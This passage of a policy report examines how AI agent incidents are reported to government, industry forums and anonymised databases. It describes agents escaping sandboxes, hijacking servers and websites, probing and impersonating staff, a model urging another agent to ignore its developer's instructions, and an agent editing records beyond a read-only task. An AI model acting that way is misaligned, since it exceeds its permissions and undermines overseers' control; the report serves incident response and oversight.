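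| Demand for immediate disclosure | Public since October, with no stated penalty |
| Process for early warnings to the government | In development |
| Task force's committee on law enforcement and consumer protection | Announced in October |
| Internal team and external auditor at each signatory | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Board committees' reviews of compliance | Companies "aim" to hold them by 31 January 2027 |
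| Task force's recommendations to the president | Due on 1 February 2027 |

None of the dates CNA lists concerns incident notification. The board reviews may take place the day before the task force's recommendations are due, so unless the companies move faster than they have promised, the task force will have to write most of its advice before it sees how well the audits work.

### NIST's report on the May workshop

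NIST has moved more slowly and given more practical detail. On 2 November it published Internal Report 8621, which covers the May workshop on AI incidents and NIST's plans for further work. More than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov, participants recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, consistent terms for classifying them, and coordinated ways to share information.

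Common terms make patterns easier to notice, and CISA's revised form for cyber incidents relies on the same idea. If two vendors' agents each went from a broken practice page to the real one, one vendor might report a "task scope violation" and the other "unexpected navigation". An analyst searching for either phrase would then find only one of the two cases.

NIST plans to set up a community of interest in which government, industry and academics would exchange lessons and help shape future guidance. MeriTalk reports that the community could hold workshops and tabletop exercises. The vendor could describe the false registration there and hear whether others had seen anything similar. The published plans describe a forum for discussion but don't mention an office to receive and investigate individual reports.

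Task Group 8, part of NIST's AI Consortium, has a narrower membership of organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, and is meant for discussing agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. In its November report, NIST wrote that it still planned to convene the group, but members had already commented on the Key Practices by October, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST also listed as future work a set of voluntary principles for incidents during training and evaluation, which seem very similar to the Key Practices. NIST probably drafted these passages before October, so some of the work may be further along than the report suggests.

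The third project is a revision of SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to incident response. NIST (2025) issued the current version in April 2025 to align incident response with its Cybersecurity Framework. The false registration would belong in the possible Part B. Without Part B, the guide would cover attacks on AI systems but not a working agent that fills in the wrong form.

NIST may also update SP 800-150, its guide to sharing cyber threat information, and wants to examine how existing guidance could cover the technical evidence and context of an AI incident. This work could eventually produce the common format that participants asked for. NIST has set no deadlines for these projects, so the task force may finish its recommendations before NIST has a format.

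### A standards body, an intelligence agency or a political task force

CAISI has the most relevant expertise because it tests advanced models from several developers, but it may not have the resources to investigate many reports. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI lacks the technical staff and computing power of large technology companies. Reproducing a rare failure takes many runs, so a shortage of computing power would limit how many reports CAISI could check.

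The NSA's knowledge of intrusion and network defence is useful when an agent steals passwords, but less useful for explaining why an agent treated two forms as interchangeable. The task force is mainly useful for its authority. Clayton said that after the visa applications came to light, the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, so it would have to ask a company to take such steps.

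That authority makes the task force harder to trust with an embarrassing report. It plans a committee with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department has also created its own AI task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, but he also says that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". A company's lawyers will find it hard to recommend candour when the government is also responsible for enforcement.

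The Justice Department says its targets are foreign actors, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It also plans to issue guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, which could reward prompt reporting. Until that guidance appears, a developer can't know how prosecutors would treat a voluntary report of a break-in by its agent.

CAISSI has a stronger reason to keep reports confidential, because developers could stop giving it their unreleased models if it didn't. But CAISI, as it was then called, said in May that evaluators from across government may take part in its tests and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. A company might reasonably ask whether incident reports would circulate in the same way. With the NSA, a developer that has foreign customers may not want to explain why it sent records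 of those customers' agents to an American intelligence agency.

For **secrecy**, the NSA is the natural choice if a transcript contains a working attack on, say, a power station. CAISSI's agreements also allow for classified testing. However, officials can't pass a classified warning to a state revenue department whose staff lack security clearance. The task force offers the least privacy. It answered Anthropic's report with a public statement, and Clayton demanded full transparency towards the public and the affected organisations.

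The NSA has the best recent record of warning others. In August, it and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. The agencies described how the attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring tools and recommended specific protections, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). But that warning concerned malicious use, and the NSA has less experience describing an agent's own mistakes.

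CAISSI can contact the developers it works with, but it had stopped publishing its research by November, and most organisations with a public form on their website have never dealt with CAISSI. Information about the false registration would probably be most useful if the vendor reported it to CAISSI, CAISSI checked other models for the same behaviour, and CISA then warned public bodies. National Law Review's summary of the Key Practices includes only the first of these steps.

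## Industry and cross-sector forums

Companies also warn one another without going through the government. Banks have exchanged reports of cyberattacks since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), and six large AI developers have had a sharing agreement since March 2025. These developers can tell one another about dangerous behavior they find in their agents, but the banks and hospitals that use the agents belong to separate groups.

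### How an ISAC works

Suppose criminals are luring a bank's staff to a fake login page. Through an ISAC, the bank's warning reaches other banks in four steps:

1. The bank joins. It pays a fee and accepts the ISAC's confidentiality rules, ideally long before it has anything to report.
2. One of its analysts submits the page's address, a description of the trick and the measure that stopped it. She adds a Traffic Light Protocol label, and can often leave out the bank's name.
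3. The ISAC's analysts compare her report with others. If two more banks have seen the same page, the analysts can combine the accounts and work out which defences helped.
4. The ISAC sends its members an alert that respects the label. Other banks block the page, and some reply with new details.

This works well partly because banks run similar systems and attract the same criminals. Agent failures cross sectors more easily, since a bank, a hospital and an accounting firm may all use the same agent.

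FS-ISAC has already used this kind of redistribution for AI. Its advisory on models that find and exploit software flaws, *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), carried a label that let anyone share it. The advisory listed instructions, such as patching external systems before internal ones. The later *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* added lessons from members with access to frontier models and marked new and changed actions in purple.

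Both advisories are about attackers who use AI. FS-ISAC's most direct public work on agents that exceed their instructions appears to be a webinar on understanding what agents do and keeping their decisions in line with business and regulatory expectations. Its members may exchange more in private, and they have reason to. In a 2026 survey of the financial industry, 52% of respondents were adopting agents, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. More than half of those were still running pilots, so a warning could reach many firms before they gave agents wide access.

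### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Meserole (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that the forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year settling what the companies could exchange, and then all of the members signed an agreement, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

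The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information defined in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The table shows how these categories apply to the Hugging Face attack and the accounting firm's false registration.

| Category | Definition | The Forum's examples | Hugging Face attack | False registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Probably fits | Arguable |
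| Threats | Threats of unauthorised access to models, or manipulation of them | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Doesn't fit, because the models were the attackers | Doesn't fit |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, model autonomy | Fits | Doesn't fit |

The false registration could count as a failure of "intended functionality", but all the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities involve attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A company could probably justify either sharing the case or withholding it.

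In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that near-misses generally belong in voluntary channels rather than mandatory reports. It also defended the narrow scope of its own agreement, arguing that a short list of serious risks brings together the engineers who work on them. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they leave no channel for sharing minor agent failures. The Forum could add a category for uninstructed actions that violate an operator's limits, which would still exclude ordinary mistakes.

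The agreement also limits recipients to using the information for nine purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents but not warning customers. A developer that learns of a weakness from a competitor can fix its own agent and release the new version. Its customers then get the fix without an explanation, so they don't know to check how much access they gave the agent.

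In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum says its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information on security vulnerabilities. The Forum says these exchanges have improved security, but it gives no figures that an outsider could check.

The report also came before the summer's incidents, which involved models from four of the six members. Those incidents don't prove the agreement failed, since a company can't share an incident it hasn't noticed. But news of one incident can prompt a search for others. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack became known, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

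In February the Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership, and in May it was exploring sharing with governments. As of September, its *Publications* page listed no announcement of either step. The Forum published briefs on security practices for agents in June and on agents that use biological tools in July, but there is no public sign that it widened the three categories.

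Even a wider agreement among six companies would not cover many agents. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June, in which publicly available models running on local computers powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread. When an agent runs on its owner's machine, the model's developer may have no transcript to share.

Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch a standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the organisation is modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. A body with similar powers could require members to share information about incidents, which the Forum's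 voluntary agreement does not.

### A proposed exchange for agent failures

In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia started, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which suits agent failures better. Under the draft, members would report incidents and near-misses confidentially and notify affected organisations promptly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* adds that reviewers would examine the whole system around the agent, including its tools, its monitoring and the people who operate it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft includes deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

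Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that ordinary vulnerability disclosure doesn't suit cases where an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have reached, because there may be no patch to issue. He expects near-misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

SAFE's draft is more specific than the Forum's categories. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that accessed another organisation's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected a problem. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies, but the false registration may not qualify even under this draft, since anyone is allowed to use a public form.

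Developers, deployers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators could take part in SAFE, and government agencies could observe but would have no control. Its membership would be much wider than the Forum's. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Microsoft, Siemens and Visa among the alliance's founding partners, but not OpenAI or Meta. Without OpenAI, SAFE would lack the developer's records of the summer's best-known incidents.

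In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) raised the concern that a single company largely directed the alliance. A developer might hesitate to report its failures to a group run by its chip supplier. In September, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts shared software projects, announced that the alliance had joined it. The move may ease the concern about control, but SAFE doesn't appear to have started taking reports.

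### What the Coalition for Secure AI offers

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, published the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) to help security teams act on a warning. It covers preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review. A team might disable an agent's tools or return to an earlier model, then replace the agent's passwords and access tokens. In the framework's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, and an engineer carries it out. Assigning these duties beforehand prevents an argument over them while an agent is still running.

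The guide mainly concerns attacks. In its summary of incident types, the closest match for the false registration is "Unexpected/Harmful Outputs", but the problem was an action on a real website, not an output. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends using material from incidents in later training. The October Key Practices warn that this kind of fix can make misbehaviour harder to detect, so the team should check afterwards that its monitors still catch it.

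The framework recommends sharing anonymised descriptions of attackers' methods with the wider community. The same practice would work for actions that agents take without being instructed to, if the description covered the agent's task, the obstacle it met and the permission it used.

### Public incident databases

Anyone can learn from a public database without joining a forum. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, mostly links to news stories, and its editors review them before publication. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and sort cases in the news. Editors can check that an article describes a real event and group articles about the same event, but they usually can't inspect the agent's logs, so if a company misstates the cause and journalists repeat it, the error may end up in the database.

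Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, has catalogued thousands of reports. In an abstract for NIST's May workshop, he cautioned that incidents alone are little help in estimating the chance of a recurrence. If a database lists ten agents that deleted files, for example, nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many agents handled files safely. Testing can supply a rate because the number of runs is known. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial test, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. The model couldn't finish the task any other way, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

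Even when companies disclose agent incidents, the public record often lacks detail. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, collected 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay between an agent's first action and disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the cases had a full account of the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, so another developer would struggle to reproduce most of these failures.

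Many more events never become public. The Free Press Journal, citing an Axios report, describes investigations into tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models behaved in ways that independent evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known harm outside the companies, and many probably don't deserve a public entry, but some could show which shortcuts agents try before one succeeds.

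GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators. An outsider may also find an incident but be unable to tell whose agent caused it. In September, the research group Transluce reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, the earliest of them 123 days before the report. The attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

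Affected organisations can shorten the delay by publishing their own reports. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, when agents in an outside company's evaluation probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI could report them because it had noticed the agents, but a small clinic might not recognise such traffic or have anyone available to write about it.

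### One finding, three notices

Even a well-documented finding needs rewriting before different organisations can use it. In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an agent to compare suppliers' invoices with the bank's records. The job requires only read access, but the agent's default set-up requests an access token that also allows changes. One invoice shows a different account number from the bank's records, so the agent edits the records to match and marks the job complete.

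A clerk noticed before any money moved. If the invoice had come from a criminal, the agent would have prepared the payment for him. A forum could send these three notices:

> **To the agent's developer (TLP:AMBER)**
>
> An agent with a read-only task changed a supplier's account number to resolve a mismatch. Nobody had told it to edit anything, but its token allowed edits. To test for this, give the agent the same task and permissions with a conflicting invoice 300 times in a sandbox, and count the edits. Make read-only access the default, and require a person to approve changes to payment details. Please send us your results and tell affected customers which tokens to replace.

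A forum could send a TLP:GREEN notice to companies that use similar agents, warning that their agent may be able to change records it only needs to read. The forum could advise them to replace the agent's token with a read-only one and then cancel the old token, since an update from the vendor may leave the old permissions in place. It could also advise them to search their logs for account numbers the agent changed and, before paying an affected supplier, to call a phone number they already had on file. Finally, it could ask them to report any unexplained change, even if they lost no money.

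> **To hospitals (TLP:CLEAR)**
>
> An AI agent at another organisation changed a supplier's payment details without permission. If you use agents, ask your IT team or vendor which records each one can change. Check agents with access to patient records or medicine orders first. Before you restrict an agent, arrange for staff to take over its urgent work. If it has changed a record, save the logs, tell the staff who rely on that record and correct it from a trusted copy.

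The developer's notice includes the conditions for reproducing the failure, which most users don't need. The hospital's notice leaves them out, so staff can forward it to any supplier. It also puts continuity of care before the technical fix, because suddenly disabling an ordering agent could delay medicines.

All three notices are meant to narrow the agent's permissions. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued in an abstract for NIST's workshop that agents have to be contained by limiting their permissions, not by dividing the network into separate parts. A firewall would have made no difference in the bank's case because the agent was allowed to connect to the records.

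SAFE's draft could speed up some of this work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the exchange could publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations for organisations to adopt directly. A bank, for example, could load a rule that flags every change an agent makes to an account number. A hospital with a small IT team would probably need its vendor to install the rule, so the forum should also ask vendors to report how many customers have it.

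### Connecting the forums

In this example the bank would naturally report to FS-ISAC, which can warn other banks. The hospital depends on Health-ISAC, the healthcare sector's equivalent, to relay the warning. The developer's competitors meet in the Frontier Model Forum, which has no announced arrangement for receiving reports from either ISAC, or for sending them reports when a developer discovers the fault.

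A dedicated AI-ISAC, which the federal government has proposed, would give everyone one place to send reports. Its analysts could notice that a bank and a hospital had trouble with the same agent, a connection that either sector's own ISAC might miss. They could also learn more about AI models than a banking specialist is likely to know.

But a new centre needs money and members, and small hospitals may not join another organisation. Customers might be reluctant to discuss a product's failures in front of the company that makes it. The centre would still need the existing ISACs to pass its advice on to the people who rely on them.

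Exchanging liaison members would be a cheaper way to connect these groups. FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC could each send someone to the Frontier Model Forum, and the Forum could send an engineer to their meetings. The liaisons could explain technical findings to people who run payment systems or hospital wards. Microsoft could provide a similar link between the Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance, since it belongs to both. However, a liaison may learn something that the agreement doesn't allow her to pass on. The arrangement would also depend on a few people, so a warning could be delayed when one of them was away.

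With a shared format, the bank could write one report and send the relevant fields to each forum. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws and a central organisation to sort them and coordinate the response. A shared format would help analysts recognise the same failure in two sectors, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone sends or reads reports. Participation in CISA's automated feed fell even though the feed had a common format.

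The cheapest useful first step is to combine liaisons with a short common format and change the Forum's terms so that members can pass mitigations to other sectors without naming the source. The forums could test this with a finding like the bank's and measure how long a hospital takes to replace its agent's token. If warnings arrive but nobody has time to analyse them across sectors, that would be a good reason to fund an AI-ISAC.

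## Removing identities from incident reports

A company that reports an agent's failure often wants to keep its name private. It can withhold the name from everyone, give it only to the organisation that receives the report, or let that organisation use the name for a while and then delete it. The choice determines whether anyone can ask the company questions later.

### Anonymous, confidential and de-identified reports

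Only the sender knows who wrote an anonymous report. The recipient of a confidential report knows the source and promises not to reveal it. The recipient of a de-identified report knew the source at first, then removed everything that pointed to it.

| Kind of report | Follow-up questions | Verification | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | None, unless the website lets the recipient reply | The recipient can test for the behaviour but can't check the sender's account of the event | The sender learns of a fix only if someone publishes it |
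| Confidential | At any time | The recipient can ask for logs and compare them with other organisations' records | The recipient can send a fix and check that it worked |
| De-identified | Until the recipient deletes the identity | As for a confidential report, until deletion | The recipient can publish a fix but can't return to the sender to check it |

False reports are hardest to catch when anonymous. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), agents are getting better at writing convincing reports, and attackers could use false ones to distract regulators from real incidents. If reports are confidential instead, the recipient knows who supposedly sent each one and can call them to check.

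### A pilot's report, step by step

The best-known system for removing identities is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

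The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, and NASA began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the FAA, which pays for the system, has promised not to ask NASA for the reports.

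NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. **Submission.** A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else files a report online or by post. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. **Screening.** Two analysts read the report within five working days. They look for urgent hazards and put together reports about the same event. The staff includes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
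3. **Call-back.** An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything confusing or missing.
4. **Removal of identity.** NASA sends the strip back to the reporter, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove the names of people and airlines, along with flight details that would give them away. NASA later destroys the original report.
5. **Database.** Reports that analysts have selected for fuller study enter a public database. For the rest, NASA keeps only a broad classification.
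6. **Alerts.** If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified warning to whoever can correct it. An urgent warning goes out without waiting for the database entry.

NASA can't require anyone to act on its warnings, but the people who receive them often do. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might overlook in bad weather. Another notice led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting, and the agency arranged a correction.

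By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, so these figures are better evidence that pilots trust the system than that it has saved lives.

### What the pilot gets in return

Pilots often file because a report can spare them a penalty, according to AOPA. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record it. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

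- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed in time, so NASA can erase its record of the pilot's identity without the pilot losing any protection.

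NASA does not remove the reporter's name or other identifying details from reports of crimes or accidents. It sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. For all other reports, the FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality.

### MITRE's version for AI

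On 2 October 2024 MITRE, which runs research centres for the federal government, launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. MITRE already ran a programme for sharing aviation safety data. According to MITRE (2024), the new initiative covers attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use.

Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for a trusted group that receives anonymised data about other incidents. A company that wants to join the group has to tell MITRE who it is, so in practice its report is at first confidential rather than anonymous.

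MITRE built the report format on STIX, a standard for exchanging threat data between security programs. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the most useful contents as details of the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. These categories suit the email flaw well. The accounting firm could report its false registration as an accident, but would have to leave the attacker's details blank.

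Little is known about how much companies use the initiative. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), the part of MITRE responsible for it, planned to speed up the sharing of anonymised incidents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) later reported more than 45 new techniques and 20 new case studies for ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, but gave no figure for incidents shared. The lack of a figure is mildly discouraging, because MITRE could publish a total without exposing anyone.

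McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would build up a shared stock of incident data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he writes that eight years after he began, they have not. He thinks companies hold back mainly for fear of lawsuits.

### Why the aviation model transfers badly

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of confidential reporting, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that such a system could make AI companies less hesitant to report incidents. But the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026 alone, so thousands of people might have written a given report once NASA removes the name. Only about a dozen companies develop frontier models,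 so removing a company's name from a report would still leave few possible sources.

NASA can also leave the aircraft type in a report, because many airlines fly the same type, whereas the name of a frontier model usually identifies its developer. A larger number of incidents would not do much to hide the source. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) describes tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a report on any one of them would still have only two possible sources.

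Developers also lack pilots' main incentive to report, which is the chance to have a penalty waived. A developer that reports a near-miss to CAISSI usually faces no penalty that the government could waive.

### Five laboratories and a July test

K-anonymity is a common measure of this kind of exposure. A report is k-anonymous if each combination of identifying details in it fits at least k organisations. If k is 1, the details point to a single organisation.

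Suppose that only five laboratories develop frontier models, and that the trade press has already published these facts about their tests:

| Laboratory | Outside evaluator? | Month of test | Model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | July | Unreleased |
| B | Yes | July | Released |
| C | Yes | May | Released |
| D | No | July | Unreleased |
| E | No | May | Released |

One laboratory shares this report: "In July, an outside evaluator was testing our unreleased model. The agent left its sandbox through a network connection that we thought the evaluator had closed." Three laboratories, A, B and C, use an outside evaluator. Of these, only A and B ran tests in July, and only A was testing an unreleased model. The report contains no name, but anyone who reads the trade press can tell that A wrote it.

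To raise k to 3, an editor could delete "unreleased" and change "in July" to "between May and July". The report would then fit A, B and C. But engineers at other companies could no longer tell whether the agent ran on a model that customers already use. Evaluators often receive unreleased models with reduced safeguards, so the engineers also wouldn't know whether the usual safeguards might have stopped the agent. And a company that hired the same evaluator would have to search three months of logs for a similar escape instead of one.

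The editor could instead keep "July" and delete the evaluator and the model's status, which leaves A, B and D as possible matches. This version also has a k of 3, but it is much less useful because it omits the evaluator, and the escape came from a misunderstanding between the developer and its evaluator. An editor therefore has to understand what caused an incident to know which details to keep.

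The editor also can't release both versions, because a reader who compared them could narrow the candidates to A and B, the only two that fit both.

Even a k of 3 gives less protection than it seems to. B knows it didn't write the report, so it has only A and C to choose between. If A has already disclosed two similar escapes, most readers will guess A. B and C may also resent being suspected of someone else's mistake.

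*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports on attacked agents should contain. It recommends replacing free text with categories broad enough that several reports fall into each. This would hide the source better, but another developer learns most from the order of the agent's steps, which a list of categories would lose. NASA prints excerpts from pilots' own accounts in its newsletter after its analysts remove the identifying details. AI reports probably need the same kind of skilled editing.

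### Clues that survive the editing

A model's writing style may reveal its developer. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had urged an agent to ignore the company's instructions. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* quotes the model's message, which includes "You do not answer to corporations or governments." Engineers who regularly read one model's transcripts may recognise its phrasing, and a competitor could give several models the same task and compare the results. An editor can paraphrase the transcript to hide the style, but investigators then lose the exact words, which may be the best clue to why the agent acted.

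**Distinctive tools** can also reveal who sent a report. If OpenAI had anonymously told other developers in July that agents had taken over an internal server for software packages, its August report would have identified it as the source. Writing only "an internal server" would have been safer, but other developers would not have known to check their package servers.

**Later press reports** are the hardest to guard against because the editor can't know what journalists will find. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI knew but had chosen not to disclose it, according to Global News. Suppose OpenAI had privately told other developers in June about agents that took over "an abandoned community website". In September, all of them could have identified it as the German wiki, and OpenAI could not have taken the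 report back.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might break into a system mainly because the resulting report would expose confidential information. If an AI agent writes or analyses the report, an attacker might also manipulate the agent into including information it should leave out. A company should therefore decide separately which records to keep and which to share.

### Delaying the report

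Waiting can increase the number of possible sources. If laboratories C and E both hire outside evaluators to test unreleased models in September, A can keep both details in its report and give the date only as "2026", so that the report could have come from A, C or E.

In the meantime, C and E would have run their tests without the warning. A short delay is reasonable for a minor near-miss, but not for a flaw that other agents may share. When a hazard is time-critical, NASA removes the identities and sends the warning promptly.

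### Publishing only totals

A central body could publish statistics, such as the share of tests in which an agent left its sandbox. California plans a similar approach, with anonymised summaries of serious incidents. Statistics can show whether a problem is growing, but an engineer can't learn from them which connection to close.

Published averages can also reveal individual reports. Suppose the body publishes the average time it took to detect an escape, but only once it has five reports. A competitor files four fake ones. When the average appears, the competitor can multiply it by five and subtract its own four figures to find the real one. Pustozerova and colleagues describe this general method as a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several.

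Differential privacy can reduce the leak by adding random noise to published figures, so that no single report changes the result much. The noise makes little difference to a total from thousands of reports, but it may hide a finding based on only five. Checking who sent each report would stop most fakes, but then somebody has to know the senders' identities.

### Using a trusted intermediary

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed that a neutral third party should collect private incident information under non-disclosure agreements and anonymise it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) added that the third party would need a secure website and a public explanation of how it anonymises reports. The third party could question the developer, reject fake reports and notice when two companies report the same failure.

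Deciding who should remove the identities is harder. The Frontier Model Forum has a mandate to set up trusted channels and takes no part in mandatory reporting, but its members are the companies whose failures it would handle. MITRE has relevant experience and also works for CISA. CAISSI can't punish anyone, but as a government body it would need a secure exemption from public-records requests. It also has to work alongside a White House task force that responded to Anthropic's report with a public rebuke.

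*Beyond Training* (2026) stresses that aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators apart. Without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators use them for political ends. By that standard, a new independent body or an office walled off inside MITRE would be better than the task force.

An intermediary for AI incident reports should probably keep identities longer than NASA does, because reproducing an agent's failure and confirming the repair may take weeks, and the developer has to be reachable throughout. Deleting the names by a fixed date after the repair would limit the time in which they could leak.

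### Writing separate versions

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for use in court. The October Key Practices also imply more than one version, since they ask for both government reports and public disclosure. Laboratory A could divide its report like this:

| Reader | Contents | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Officials or an intermediary | A's name, the exact model and date, the transcript and the evaluator's network settings | Question A, compare the case with others and check the repair |
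| Other developers | "An outside evaluator's test between May and July", the agent's steps in paraphrase, the type of connection and a way to reproduce the escape | Test their own agents and agree with their evaluators who closes each connection |
| The public | "In 2026, a test agent left its sandbox because a developer wrongly thought its evaluator had closed a connection", and whether it affected anyone outside | See what went wrong and whether it did any harm |

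Each version of a report should contain only details that also appear in the next more detailed version. A reader who obtains both the public version and the developers' version then learns nothing beyond what the developers' version contains. If the public version gave the month and the developers' version didn't, a reader could combine them to learn more than either contains, as in the case of A and B.

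Separate versions seem the best general remedy because they give each reader the details that reader can use. They take more work, and they depend on officials keeping the full version confidential. Because there are so few developers, the middle version will sometimes be too revealing to send. The developer could then send only a test that reproduces the failure, without describing the incident that led to it.

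### When someone needs the name

An intermediary could have told Services Australia when and how an agent got into its portal without naming OpenAI. But the agency would also have wanted to know what the agent copied and where the copies went, and only OpenAI could answer that. In the Hugging Face case, removing server names from both companies' records would have eliminated one of the clues that linked their investigations.

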